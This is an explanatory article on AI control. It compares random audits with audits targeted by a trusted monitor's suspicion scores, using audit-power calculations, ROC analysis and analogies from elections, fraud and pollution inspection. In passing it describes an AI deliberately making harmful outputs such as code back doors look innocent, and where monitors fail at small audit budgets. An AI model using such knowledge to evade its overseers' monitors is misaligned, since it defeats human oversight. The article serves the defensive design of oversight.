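# Choosing which AI outputs humans audit: suspicion scores from a trusted monitor compared with uniform sampling

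## Why can't humans simply audit a random sample?

AI systems now produce far more than people can read, so whoever runs an audit has to choose which outputs people will check carefully. The simplest method is to pick outputs at random. The alternative is to have a second AI model score every output for how suspicious it looks, then give people the ones with the highest scores. AI safety researchers developed this alternative to get useful work out of a capable model without having to assume that the model is honest.

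In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) describe the setting statistically. An AI system proposes a series of decisions, each with a score that may come from a separate verifier model. Someone must either accept each decision as it stands or have an expert review it. Reviewing every decision would cost too much. But nobody learns whether a decision was wrong unless an expert reviews it, so an unaudited error looks like any other decision.

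In software, the volume of output has outgrown people's capacity to review it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, and that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but they are close to the right measure of a reviewer's workload, and the company calls human code review "a new bottleneck". On GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, developers and their agents made about one billion commits (saved sets of changes) in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect the volume of AI work to overwhelm human oversight long before the work becomes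 too difficult for experts to understand.

### Terms

An *output* is one unit of AI work that a person can audit: an answer, a code change, or the full transcript of an agent, meaning an AI system that carries out a task over many steps. A *failure* is an output that a careful human audit should reject, whether it arose by accident or by intent. Every other output is *benign*. A *trusted monitor* is a model, often older or weaker than the one it watches, that people judge unlikely to hide failures deliberately. It gives each output a *suspicion score*, with higher values meaning that the output is more likely to be a failure. (Gibbs and colleagues work with a confidence score, which runs the other way.)

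The *audit budget*, b, is the share of all outputs that people can inspect. In *uniform sampling*, they inspect outputs chosen at random, each with probability b. In *score-targeted auditing*, they instead inspect the fraction b with the highest suspicion scores.

A monitor can be judged by the shares of failures and benign outputs that score above a threshold. The *true-positive rate*, T(b), is the share of failures that pass the threshold when humans can audit a fraction b of all outputs. The *false-positive rate* is the share of benign outputs that pass. For example, if an AI system produces 100,000 outputs and people can audit 1,000 of them, b is 1%. If ten of the outputs are failures and six of them have scores among the 1,000 highest, the true-positive rate is 60%. The other 994 audited outputs are benign, out of 99,990 benign outputs in all, so the false-positive rate is just under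 1%. A random sample of 1,000 would include, on average, 1% of the failures and 1% of the benign outputs.

*Audit power* is the probability that the audit finds at least one failure when failures are present. Finding one is a sensible target because a single confirmed failure usually leads to a wider investigation. We assume for now that the auditor recognises every failure they review.

### The chance that a random audit finds anything

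Write N for the number of outputs, n for the number of audits and k for the number of failures. There are C(N, n) ways to choose n outputs from N, and C(N − k, n) of them avoid every failure. With a random draw all choices are equally likely, so

probability of missing every failure = C(N − k, n) / C(N, n).

Statisticians call this the hypergeometric model. *Presence/Absence Discovery Sampling (Discover Unacceptable Grid Cells)*, a help page from the American national laboratory PNNL, uses the term "discovery sampling" for computing the chance of at least one hit with this model. The model needs a yes-or-no result for each item, such as contaminated or clean.

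A simpler form comes from looking at the failures one at a time, a trick that Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, use for election audits. The first failure escapes the draw with probability (N − n)/N, which is 1 − b. Given that it escaped, the second escapes with probability (N − n − 1)/(N − 1), which is slightly smaller, and so on through all k. The chance that every one of them escapes is therefore at most (1 − b)^k, and

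audit power ≥ 1 − (1 − b)^k.

The bound is practically exact at these sizes. For fifty failures in the running example, it differs from the hypergeometric answer by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. It is exact if the auditors select each output independently as it arrives, with a 1% chance each time, though the number of audits will then vary slightly around 1,000.

| Failures among 100,000 outputs | Chance that 1,000 random audits find at least one | Random audits needed for a 95% chance |
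|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 95,000 |
| 10 | 9.6% | about 25,900 |
| 50 | 39.5% | about 5,800 |
| 300 | 95.1% | about 990 |

If there are ten failures, the audit finds none of them nine times out of ten. Finding no failures is therefore good evidence that there aren't 300, but almost no evidence that there aren't ten.

Aslam and colleagues offer a rule of thumb for remembering the table. For 95% confidence of catching at least one bad item, an audit must be large enough to find three on average. If there are ten failures, a 1% audit finds 0.1 on average. They conclude that a flat 1% audit, which California law required for its elections, is adequate only when there are about 300 or more corrupted items to find, whatever the size of the election. Ruling out fraud entirely would require testing every item.

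Election auditors have an advantage that people auditing AI mostly lack, because a cheat must corrupt some minimum number of precincts to change the result, and the margin of victory sets that minimum. In one of the paper's examples, the margin is 1% in a county of 400 precincts. If a cheat would not dare to change more than a fifth of the votes in any precinct, at least ten precincts must be bad, and auditing 103 precincts at random will find at least one of them with 95% probability. The model assumes that the adversary corrupts as few items as possible. An AI system that intends harm may need only one bad output, such as a code change that opens a back door, because there is no margin of victory to raise the minimum.

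### Common failures are easy

Random audits work very well when failures are common. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of AI research and development, and fail the piece if nobody can explain it. A failure there is a gap in human understanding, so it is a different thing from a bad output, but the arithmetic is the same. They calculate how many randomly chosen audits it takes to find at least one failure:

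| Failure rate | 50% chance | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

If a quarter of the outputs would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, and Bodkin and colleagues consider 17 audits a modest budget for three months. At a 5% failure rate, reaching the same 99% chance takes only 90 audits. But if just ten of 100,000 outputs would fail, a rate of 0.01%, it takes about 36,900.

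The total number of outputs hardly affects a random sample's chance of catching a failure if the failure rate stays the same. Aslam and colleagues compare this to well-mixed sand with a fixed fraction of black grains, where a handful will very likely include a black one whether it came from a cup or a beach. But if the number of black grains is fixed, more sand makes them harder to find. Ten are easy to find in a cup and almost impossible to find on a beach. Random sampling likewise becomes less likely to catch an AI system's serious failures when they stay few while its benign work grows.

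For their figures, Bodkin and colleagues explicitly assume that auditors choose at random, without looking for signs of risk, and that failures are independent of one another. The second assumption is stricter than necessary. For a given number of failures in a pile, the chance that a random draw includes one is the same whether or not the failures share a cause. Clustering would matter if auditors drew a whole team's or a whole day's work at a time.

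### How small real budgets are

An audit budget of 1% is generous by current standards. In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. The system reads each session after it ends, including the agent's internal reasoning, and sends suspicious cases to people. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the system had covered tens of millions of coding transcripts in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity. Many of those alerts came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour.

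If "tens of millions" means ten million, 1,000 alerts amount to 0.01% of the transcripts. At fifty million, the share is 0.002%. These shares are only a rough guide to OpenAI's audit budget, because the number of alerts depends on where the company set its threshold, and people may have read other transcripts as well. Still, they are at least a hundred times smaller than the 1% in the running example. If OpenAI had drawn 1,000 transcripts at random from ten million that included fifty failures, it would have had a 0.5% chance of drawing at least one failure. For a 95% chance, the ten million would have had to include about 30,000 failures.

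In September 2026, Anthropic ran a larger search while investigating security incidents that had occurred during cybersecurity evaluations of Claude. It scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. This first pass flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%. One person spending five minutes on each would need nearly 400 working years to read them, so Claude reviewed them instead. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and nothing else as severe.

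If each incident sat in a single transcript, 1,000 random audits would have had about one chance in 120,000 of including any of the four. People would have had to read more than half of the archive for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The comparison somewhat overstates the scan's advantage, because Anthropic knew by then what kind of trouble it was looking for, and monitors in everyday use often run without that information.

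### What random selection does well

Still, only uniform sampling works without a monitor. Each failure has the same chance b of being audited, whatever it looks like. A model that cannot predict the draw cannot lower that chance by making a bad output look innocent, and a failure of a kind nobody has thought of is as likely to be audited as a familiar one. Under score-targeted auditing, an output with a low score has no chance of being audited.

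Financial auditors value the same property. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling for public companies, requires a sample that can be expected to represent the whole, so every item "should have an opportunity to be selected". A representative sample also lets an auditor draw conclusions about the rest, such as how common failures are. The standard also states that sampling the recorded items will never reveal an item left out of the records. Likewise, if nobody logged an AI agent's transcript, no method of choosing among the logged ones will select it.

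The same standard describes sampling as especially useful when the auditor has no special knowledge of where the errors are. Under the standard, auditors who know that some accounts are more likely to contain misstatements should use that knowledge in planning the audit, and should individually examine any item for which they cannot justify the risk of relying on a sample. Aslam and colleagues, whose paper is about random draws, suggest that election officials may also want to examine precincts with surprising or suspicious results. Bodkin and colleagues likewise say that when failure rates are low, auditors have to rely on signs of risk to find problems early. A suspicion score provides such a sign for every output.

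## How does auditing the most suspicious outputs raise the chance of catching a failure?

The auditors run the trusted monitor on every output to get a suspicion score, sort the outputs from highest score to lowest, and audit from the top of the list until the budget runs out. In the running example of 100,000 outputs and 1,000 audits, they read the 1,000 highest-scoring outputs, and the score of the 1,000th is the threshold.

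Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling every score would leave the same 1,000 outputs at the top. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. *A Bipartite Ranking Approach to the Two-Sample Problem* (2023) lists among the curve's basic properties that any strictly increasing change to the scores does not alter it. A score of 90 out of 100 therefore need not mean a 90% chance of failure. A monitor whose scores are all far too high is still useful for choosing audits if it ranks failures above benign outputs.

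### The budget is nearly the false-positive rate

Write p for the share of outputs that are failures. Every audited output is either a failure or benign, so

b = p × T(b) + (1 − p) × FPR,

where FPR is the false-positive rate. Bank regulators use the same bookkeeping for loans. Tasche (2006), in *Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates*, writes the distribution of credit scores as p times the distribution among borrowers who will default, plus 1 − p times the distribution among the rest. Adding up each distribution on the audited side of the threshold gives the equation.

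If ten of the 100,000 outputs are failures, p is 0.01%. Suppose that T(1%), the true-positive rate at a 1% budget, is 30%. The 1,000 audited outputs then include three failures and 997 benign outputs. Those 997 are about 0.997% of all benign outputs, so the false-positive rate is almost equal to the budget. When failures are rare, auditors with a 1% budget can therefore read T(1%) off the ROC curve at a false-positive rate of 1%.

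This shortcut does not work when failures are common. If 3.5% of outputs were failures, an audit of 1% of outputs could include at most 29% of the failures. A perfect ranking would reach that limit with a false-positive rate of zero. In general, T(b), the share of failures included in the audit, cannot exceed b/p, where b is the share of outputs audited and p is the share of outputs that are failures.

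### Lift and audit power

Auditing the highest-scoring outputs instead of a random sample of the same size changes a failure's chance of being audited from b to T(b). The ratio T(b)/b, called the *lift*, is how many times more likely a failure is to be audited. If T(1%) is 30%, the lift is 30. A lift of 1 means the scores do no better than chance, and a lift below 1 means they do worse, because failures tend to score lower than benign outputs. At a 1% budget, the lift cannot exceed 100, because an audit can catch at most 100% of failures.

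With ten failures, the auditors can expect to see three of them, against 0.1 in a random sample. If each failure independently has a 30% chance of scoring above the threshold, all ten fall below it with probability 0.7^10, or 2.8%. The audit power is therefore 97%, up from 9.6%. The general formula is

audit power = 1 − (1 − T(b))^k,

which is the formula for random audits with T(b) in place of b. So 1,000 score-targeted audits are as powerful here as 30,000 random ones.

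| Failures among 100,000 outputs | Power of 1,000 random audits | Power if T(1%) is 10% | Power if T(1%) is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 30% |
| 3 | 3% | 27% | 66% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 65% | 97% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

With a lift of 30, a single failure still has a 70% chance of being missed. The figures further down the table are high because there are many independent chances to catch a failure. If all ten failures shared one score, the chance of catching at least one could be as low as 30%.

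Most outputs the auditors read will still be benign. Multiplying p by the lift gives the share of failures among audited outputs, which is 0.3% here. The auditors would read about 330 outputs for each failure they found, compared with 10,000 under uniform sampling.

### The best possible ranking

The possible lift depends on what evidence the monitor has and how well it uses that evidence to rank outputs. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, implies that the best ranking for any given evidence orders outputs by their *likelihood ratio*, which is how often the evidence appears among failures divided by how often it appears among benign outputs. If a pattern appears in 12% of failures and 0.2% of benign outputs, its likelihood ratio is 60.

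The way to get the highest true-positive rate for a given false-positive rate is to flag every case whose likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold and toss a biased coin for cases exactly at the threshold (Hajek and Kang, *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Optimal Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves*, 2022). A larger budget only lowers the threshold, so the same ranking is best at every budget.

An invented example shows why. Imagine a monitor that can distinguish only four kinds of code change:

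| Kind of change | Share of benign outputs | Share of failures | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handles passwords and opens a network connection | 0.2% | 12% | 60 |
| Switches off a test | 0.8% | 18% | 22.5 |
| Alters many files at once | 5% | 20% | 4 |
| Anything else | 94% | 50% | 0.53 |

Because failures are rare, a 1% budget covers about 1% of the benign outputs. Auditors who work down the table can read every password change and every switched-off test, which catches 30% of the failures. If they skipped the switched-off tests and used that part of the budget on changes to many files, they could read only 16% of those changes, and that part of the budget would catch 3.2% of all failures instead of 18%. Any other departure from the order also catches fewer failures, because it replaces some outputs with an equal number among which failures are rarer.

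A shorter argument starts from the expected number of failures in an audit, which is the sum of the audited outputs' probabilities of being failures. This sum is largest when auditors pick the outputs with the highest probabilities. These outputs also have the highest likelihood ratios, because the probability of failure always rises with the likelihood ratio. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* makes this point about a patient's probability of disease given a test result, and adds that the probability is easier to work with than the ratio. It therefore makes sense to have a monitor estimate how likely each output is to be a failure, as long as the estimates rank the outputs correctly.

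Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, show that the slope of the ROC curve at any threshold equals the likelihood ratio of the outputs there. For the four kinds of change, the slope starts at 60, then drops to 22.5 at a false-positive rate of 0.2% and to 4 at 1%. The slope measures what the next few audits would add, while the lift is an average over all the audits so far. Doubling the budget from 1% to 2% would raise the true-positive rate only from 30% to 34%, and the lift would fall from 30 to 17.

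When the ranking follows the likelihood ratio, the slope never rises as the budget grows. Gneiting and Vogel prove the converse, that if the slope never rises, a higher score never means a lower chance of failure. A stretch where a monitor's curve gets steeper therefore suggests that some outputs are in the wrong order, though curves drawn from limited data nearly always have a few such stretches. One fix is to treat neighbouring scores as tied when their failure rates are out of order.

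The lemma gives a ceiling that a real monitor will fall short of. The ceiling depends on the evidence the monitor sees, so it may be higher for a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning as well as its code. It also depends on the mix of failures. If a new kind of attack appeared, the likelihood ratios would change, and a ranking tuned to familiar failures might no longer be close to the best.

### When some failures are worse than others

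A back door matters more than a clumsy function, although the argument so far counts every failure equally. Auditors who care about harm should rank outputs by expected harm, which is the probability of failure multiplied by the damage it would do. An output with a 20% chance of wasting an hour of someone's time has an expected harm of 0.2 hours. One with a 1% chance of causing 1,000 hours of repairs has an expected harm of ten hours, so auditors should check it first even though it is much less likely to be a failure.

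Fraud teams can weigh possible losses alongside suspicion fairly easily because each payment has an amount. *Tradeoffs in Streaming Binary Classification under Limited Inspection Resources* (Hassanzadeh, Dervovic and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier system that values each transaction by both its amount and its suspicion score. AI outputs rarely have a monetary value, so the auditors or the monitor would have to estimate the possible damage, perhaps from what the agent had access to, since a mistake on a live server can do more harm than the same mistake on a test machine.

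Ranking outputs by expected harm will usually find fewer failures than ranking them by probability of failure, but more harmful ones. An audit that ranks by expected harm should therefore be judged by the share of total harm it catches instead of by T(b).

### Tied scores

A monitor that scores 100,000 outputs with whole numbers from 0 to 10 may give thousands of them the top score. If 3% of the benign outputs get a 10, about 3,000 outputs are tied, and auditors who can check only 1,000 must choose among them at random. This random choice corresponds to the biased coin in Hajek and Kang's rule, with each tied output having about a one-in-three chance of being audited.

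If six of the ten failures also get a 10, each of the six has a one-in-three chance of audit, so T(1%) is 20% even though the monitor gave its top score to 60% of the failures. If all ten failures got a 10, T(1%) would still be only 33%. A developer may accurately report that a monitor catches 60% of failures at a 3% false-positive rate, but a team with a 1% budget cannot reach that figure.

A tie appears as a straight line on the ROC curve. Gneiting and Vogel explain that the points along this line represent random choices between the two thresholds at its ends. In this example, the line runs from the origin to a false-positive rate of 3%, so the lift is 20 at every budget up to about 3%. Cutting the budget from 1% to 0.1% would reduce T(b) from 20% to 2% without changing the lift.

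The random draw among tied outputs has to be deliberate, because many sorting programs leave tied items in their original order. The "top 1,000" could then be the first third of the tied outputs to arrive, and those from later in the day would have no chance of being audited.

A tie-breaker is better than a random draw if it gives any information about which outputs are failures. Auditors could ask the monitor for scores on a finer scale, average its scores over several runs, or use a second monitor on only the tied outputs. The gain can be large. If the monitor in the code example gave the first three kinds of change the same score, 6% of the benign outputs would tie with half of the failures. With ties broken at random, a 1% audit would catch about 8% of the failures, compared with 30% when the monitor scores the three kinds differently.

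### Choosing from a finished batch or as outputs arrive

Ranking outputs by suspicion requires a complete list of them. Code changes can often wait for a nightly audit, but a payment or an agent's command on a live server may not be able to. The auditors then have to decide whether to audit each output as it arrives, without knowing what scores will come later.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues measured the cost of deciding early in payment fraud. In their model, transactions arrive at random, at a rate that varies over the day. An inspector recognises fraud without error but can check only a fixed fraction of the expected arrivals, and cannot go back to a transaction after letting it pass. They compared four ways of choosing:

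- **Random sampling** ignores the scores. It detects a share of the frauds equal to the budget, and the paper treats it as the worst case, equivalent to using a classifier with no skill.
- **A fixed threshold** stays the same all day. For a 1% budget, the best choice is the score that 1% of transactions exceed. If the threshold is too low, the inspector uses up the budget early and misses later frauds. If it is too high, some inspections go unused.
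- **A moving threshold** depends on the time and on how many inspections remain. It is higher when few are left, and it falls to zero at the end of the day, when an unused inspection is worth nothing.
- **Batch selection** waits until the end of the day and takes the highest scores. It is impractical for live payments, but it sets an upper limit for the threshold methods.

The researchers tested these methods on 183 days of online purchases, averaging about 3,200 a day, of which 3.5% were fraudulent. They used budgets of up to 20%. With their best classifier, the moving threshold's detection rate stayed within one percentage point of batch selection's, and the fixed threshold's stayed within five. The fixed threshold came closest to batch selection at small budgets. A weaker classifier detected fewer frauds at every budget, and the gap was largest at very small budgets.

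Deciding live therefore reduced performance only slightly on these data, but the test was easy for thresholds. The researchers randomly divided the days between setting up the methods and testing them, so both sets came from the same six months. When an AI developer switches to a new model, all the scores may shift overnight. A fixed threshold could then send people far too many outputs, or hardly any.

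Chance variation is a smaller problem, and it shrinks in relative terms as volume grows. If 100,000 independent outputs each have a 1% chance of passing a fixed threshold, the number that pass will usually be within about 60 of the expected 1,000. With 3,200 outputs a day, it will usually be within about 11 of the expected 32. A team with a strict daily budget therefore has more to gain from a moving threshold at the lower volume.

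These data also contained about 113 frauds a day, which makes fraud far more common than serious failures may be in AI work. The experiment is good evidence about how much is lost by deciding early, but much weaker evidence about finding ten failures among 100,000 outputs.

Auditors of AI systems can often avoid the problem by waiting. OpenAI's staff, for example, could rank a whole day's coding sessions before choosing which to read. But an agent may already have done harm by the time anyone looks.

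### Pollution inspections in Gujarat

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a field experiment that compared inspectors' choices with random selection. Staff at the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat normally use their own judgement to decide which industrial plants to inspect. The researchers doubled the inspection rate at a treatment group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra inspections at random.

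The experiment covered 960 plants, half of them in the treatment group (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"*, 2018). Plants in both groups had averaged about 1.2 inspections in the year before the study. The officials who decided on penalties did not know which group an inspection report came from, so they could not go easier on plants inspected at random.

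Doubling the inspections had little effect. Among plants that did not receive a separate audit treatment, the share of pollution readings within the legal limit rose by 3.7 percentage points, from about 61%, and there is only weak evidence that this was more than chance. Duflo and colleagues suggest that poor targeting was the reason, because the random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the inspections the regulator chose itself. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, half of the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten.

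The researchers then built a model of the regulator and the plants, using the experiment to estimate its main quantities. In their simulations, inspections that the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. This figure is simulated, and it measures how much plants cleaned up, which depends on penalties and costs as well as on which plants the inspectors visited, so it is not a lift of three.

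More direct evidence also suggests that the regulator's judgement was informative. After the experiment, the researchers measured pollution themselves and did not give the regulator the results. Over the following year, control plants that emitted at least five times the legal limit received 0.67 more inspections (standard error 0.33) than otherwise similar plants within the limit. The average plant received 1.4. The estimate is imprecise, but the regulator's general tendency to inspect dirtier plants more often was just as strong after accounting for its own recent readings. This suggests that its staff knew things about the plants that those readings did not show.

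Duflo and colleagues judge the regulator's information to be poor and conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions, but poor information did not make random inspection the better policy. In further simulations, they varied how much of the difference in pollution between plants the regulator could observe. When it could observe only 15%, the best policy concentrated inspections on the few plants with the most alarming signs. When it could observe 60%, the best policy spread inspections more widely, to reach moderately dirty plants that could clean up cheaply.

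## Why does the ROC curve near zero matter more than overall accuracy?

Developers usually sum up a monitor's performance in a single number, such as its accuracy or the area under its ROC curve. Neither measures how many failures a small audit would catch.

Accuracy is the share of outputs that a monitor classifies correctly. If ten of 100,000 outputs are failures, a monitor that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate. If a second monitor flags its 1,000 highest-scoring outputs and three of them are failures, it wrongly flags 997 benign outputs and misses seven failures, so its accuracy is only 99.0%. Yet only the second monitor helps an auditor find failures.

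The area under the ROC curve, or *AUC*, avoids this problem because it does not depend on how common failures are. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen benign output, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. But it also equals the average true-positive rate across all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, and auditors can use only a small part of that range. Auditors with a 1% budget can use only the first hundredth, which contributes at most 0.01 to the AUC, and auditors with a 0.1% budget can use only the first thousandth. More than half of any useful monitor's AUC comes from false-positive rates above 50%, where people would have to read at least 50,000 of the 100,000 outputs. Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl (2023), in *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?*, object that AUC gives equal emphasis to every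 threshold when most are far from the one a practitioner would use.

With an AUC of 0.90, a 1% audit could therefore catch almost any share of the failures. Suppose 90% of failures score above every benign output and the other 10% score below all of them. The AUC is 0.90, and a 1% audit catches at least 90% of the failures. Now suppose a tenth of the benign outputs score above every failure, and the other benign outputs score below every failure. The AUC is still 0.90, but a 1% audit catches no failures, because auditors would have to read about 10,000 benign outputs before reaching one.

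### Three monitors with the same AUC

The three less extreme monitors below also differ a great deal, though all have an AUC of 0.90. To find T(b) for each, we set the cutoff so that a share b of benign outputs score above it, then calculate the share of failures that also score above it. As before, we treat the budget as equal to the false-positive rate because failures are rare.

**Monitor A** gives benign outputs exponentially distributed scores with a mean of 1, and failures exponentially distributed scores with a mean of 9. The share of benign outputs above a cutoff s is e^(−s), and the share of failures above it is e^(−s/9), which is the ninth root of the benign share. So

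T(b) = b^(1/9).

The area under this curve is 1/(1 + 1/9) = 0.90. At a 1% budget, T is 0.01^(1/9), or 60%. At a 0.1% budget, it is 0.001^(1/9), or 46%. Dowd, Blette and colleagues (2024), in *An overview of methods for receiver operating characteristic analysis*, derive this family of curves from exponential data and note that other pairs of distributions produce the same curves. A real monitor could therefore have the same curve as A without exponential scores.

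**Monitor B** gives both groups normally distributed scores with the same spread. Benign scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and failures have a mean of m. Write z for the cutoff and Φ(x) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. A failure exceeds the cutoff with probability Φ(m − z). To find m, take the difference between a random failure's score and a random benign score. It has a mean of m and a standard deviation of √2, so it is positive with probability Φ(m/√2). Setting that to 0.90 gives m = 1.2816 × √2 = 1.81, and

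T(b) = Φ(1.81 − z).

A 1% budget puts z at 2.33 standard deviations, and Φ(−0.51) is 30%. A 0.1% budget puts z at 3.09, and Φ(−1.28) is 10%.

**Monitor C** is the same except that failure scores are only half as spread out as benign ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference between a failure and a benign score now has a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.25) = 1.118, so m is 1.2816 × 1.118 = 1.43, and

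T(b) = Φ((1.43 − z)/0.5).

At a 1% audit budget, the cutoff is 1.79 standard deviations above the mean of the failures' score distribution, and 3.7% of failures exceed it. At 0.1%, the cutoff is 3.31 standard deviations above that mean, and only 0.05% of failures exceed it.

| Budget | Monitor A | Monitor B | Monitor C | Uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93% | 97% | 99.8% | 50% |
| 10% | 77% | 70% | 62% | 10% |
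| 1% | 60% | 30% | 3.7% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 46% | 10% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 36% | 2.8% | 0.0002% | 0.01% |

The monitors' ranking reverses between the top row and the others. Because the areas under their curves are equal, a monitor that catches fewer failures at low false-positive rates must catch more at higher ones. Monitor C is therefore the best of the three for people who can read half of all outputs and by far the worst for people who can read 1%. Tests at moderate false-positive rates would reveal little of this difference. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) sets its audit budget at a 10% false-positive rate, where these three monitors would catch 77%, 70% and 62% of failures and look similar.

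### When targeting does worse than a random draw

At a 0.1% budget, monitor C catches 0.05% of failures and a random draw catches 0.1%, so auditors would catch more by sampling at random. The two methods catch the same share of failures at a budget of about 0.2%, and C gets steadily worse below that.

Monitor C ranks a random failure above a random benign output nine times out of ten. But the failures' scores cluster about 1.4 standard deviations above the benign average, and hardly any are much higher. Benign scores spread more widely, so the top of the list consists almost entirely of benign outputs. A score of 1.9 is the strongest evidence of failure, with a likelihood ratio of about 7.9. Above 3.08 the ratio is below 1, so every output in the top 0.1% is less likely to be a failure than one picked at random.

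Auditors who knew this could skip the top of the list and read the outputs scoring close to 1.9. That would raise T(0.1%) from 0.05% to 0.8%, and T(1%) from 3.7% to 7.8%. This would be the best possible use of monitor C's scores because it follows the likelihood ratio, but it requires knowing the shape of both distributions, which a team that has seen only a few failures is unlikely to know.

Radiologists call this dip below the chance line a "hook". *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters* (Hillis, Smith and Chen, 2022) uses the same normal model for doctors' ratings of medical images and cites earlier work that found no hooks in curves fitted to reliable data. Ratings typically vary more for diseased patients than for healthy ones, which is the opposite of monitor C. This is a reason to doubt that C is typical, but it is weaker evidence about budgets of 0.1%, because a study of a few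 hundred healthy patients has, on average, less than one of them beyond that point. Hillis and colleagues also regard a hook as noticeable only when healthy scores are more than four times as spread out as diseased ones. Monitor C's ratio is two, and its hook occupies the first 0.2% of the plot's width.

In privacy research, an attack can beat chance overall and still do worse than chance at low false-positive rates. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tested a simple membership inference attack, which tries to determine whether a particular example was in a model's training data. The attack guesses that an image was in an image classifier's training data if the classifier makes a small error on it. On an equal mix of training images and other images, it was right 60% of the time. But at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it identified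 no training images, and it did no better than chance at any false-positive rate below 20%. Among the 1% of images with the smallest errors, where the attack should have been most confident, it was right only 48% of the time. It correctly ruled out all of the 1% with the largest errors.

That attack could rule images out but was useless for picking them. A monitor could similarly earn a high AUC by recognising routine work, yet fail to pick out unsafe work. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) reports a monitor of this general sort. It had an AUC of 0.92 over single attempts at a task but caught none of 38 unsafe cases at a 5% false-alarm budget.

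A monitor with a low AUC can also do well at small audit budgets. Li and Yu (2026), in *Design-based causal inference for ROC curves*, illustrate their method with two normal distributions, one with a mean one unit higher and three times the spread of the other. If the wider distribution were a monitor's scores for failures and the narrower one its scores for benign outputs, the AUC would be only 0.62. But the monitor would catch 33% of failures at a 1% budget and 24% at 0.1%, more than monitor B does with its AUC of 0.90. Some failures would score very low, but others would score higher than almost any benign output, and a small audit catches only those high-scoring failures.

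### Where strange but benign outputs come from

A monitor that treats unusual outputs as suspicious will also give high scores to unusual legitimate work. Škvára and colleagues make this point about computer security, where detectors look for rare events because attacks are rare, "but not every rare event is an attack". For example, an agent testing a company's own defences may write working exploit code, and one recovering a broken server may delete files and handle passwords. Either transcript could look more alarming than a code change with a subtle back door.

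Even a small number of such outputs can use up a small audit budget. Suppose monitor B scores 100,000 outputs, of which 200 are legitimate security tests that outscore every failure. With 100 audits, the auditors read only security tests, and T(0.1%) drops from 10% to zero. With 1,000 audits, 800 are left for other outputs, and T(1%) drops from 30% to 28%. The AUC falls only from 0.900 to 0.898.

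If a monitor scores every step an agent takes and the transcript gets the highest of those scores, long benign transcripts can also crowd the top of the list, because they have more chances to produce a false alarm. Gao calculates that a 5% false-positive rate per step becomes 40% for a transcript with ten independent steps, and 64% for one with twenty. A monitor can therefore have a low false-positive rate per step and still fill the top of the list with long, harmless sessions. Since people audit transcripts, the relevant ROC curve is the one computed over transcripts.

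Similar failures can add to the problem. If most of them are the same kind of subtle mistake, they may all receive similar, moderately high scores, as failures do under monitor C. The benign outputs include every other sort of work people give to AI, so their scores may well vary more.

### What a smaller budget does to lift and power

Lift rises for monitors A and B as the budget shrinks, while T(b) itself falls.

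| Budget | Lift of A | Lift of B | Lift of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 1% | 60 | 30 | 3.7 |
| 0.1% | 464 | 101 | 0.46 |
| 0.01% | about 3,600 | 283 | 0.02 |

Each tenfold cut in the audit budget multiplies monitor A's lift by 7.7 but lowers its true-positive rate by 23%. For monitor B, cutting the budget from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the lift by 3.3 but lowers the true-positive rate by two thirds. Each audit is more likely to find a failure because the audited outputs have higher suspicion scores on average, but there are fewer audits, so they catch fewer failures in total. If a team reported only lift, a budget cut would therefore look like an improvement.

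Monitor C's lift does not follow this pattern. It is highest at budgets of several percent and falls sharply at smaller ones. As the budget approaches zero, a monitor's lift grows without limit if failures have the heavier upper tail, meaning the larger share of extremely high scores, and falls to zero if benign outputs do.

For ten failures whose scores are independent of one another, the chance of catching at least one is as follows:

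| Method | 1,000 audits (1%) | 100 audits (0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | over 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Monitor B | 97% | 65% |
| Monitor C | 31% | 0.5% |
| Uniform sampling | 9.6% | 1.0% |

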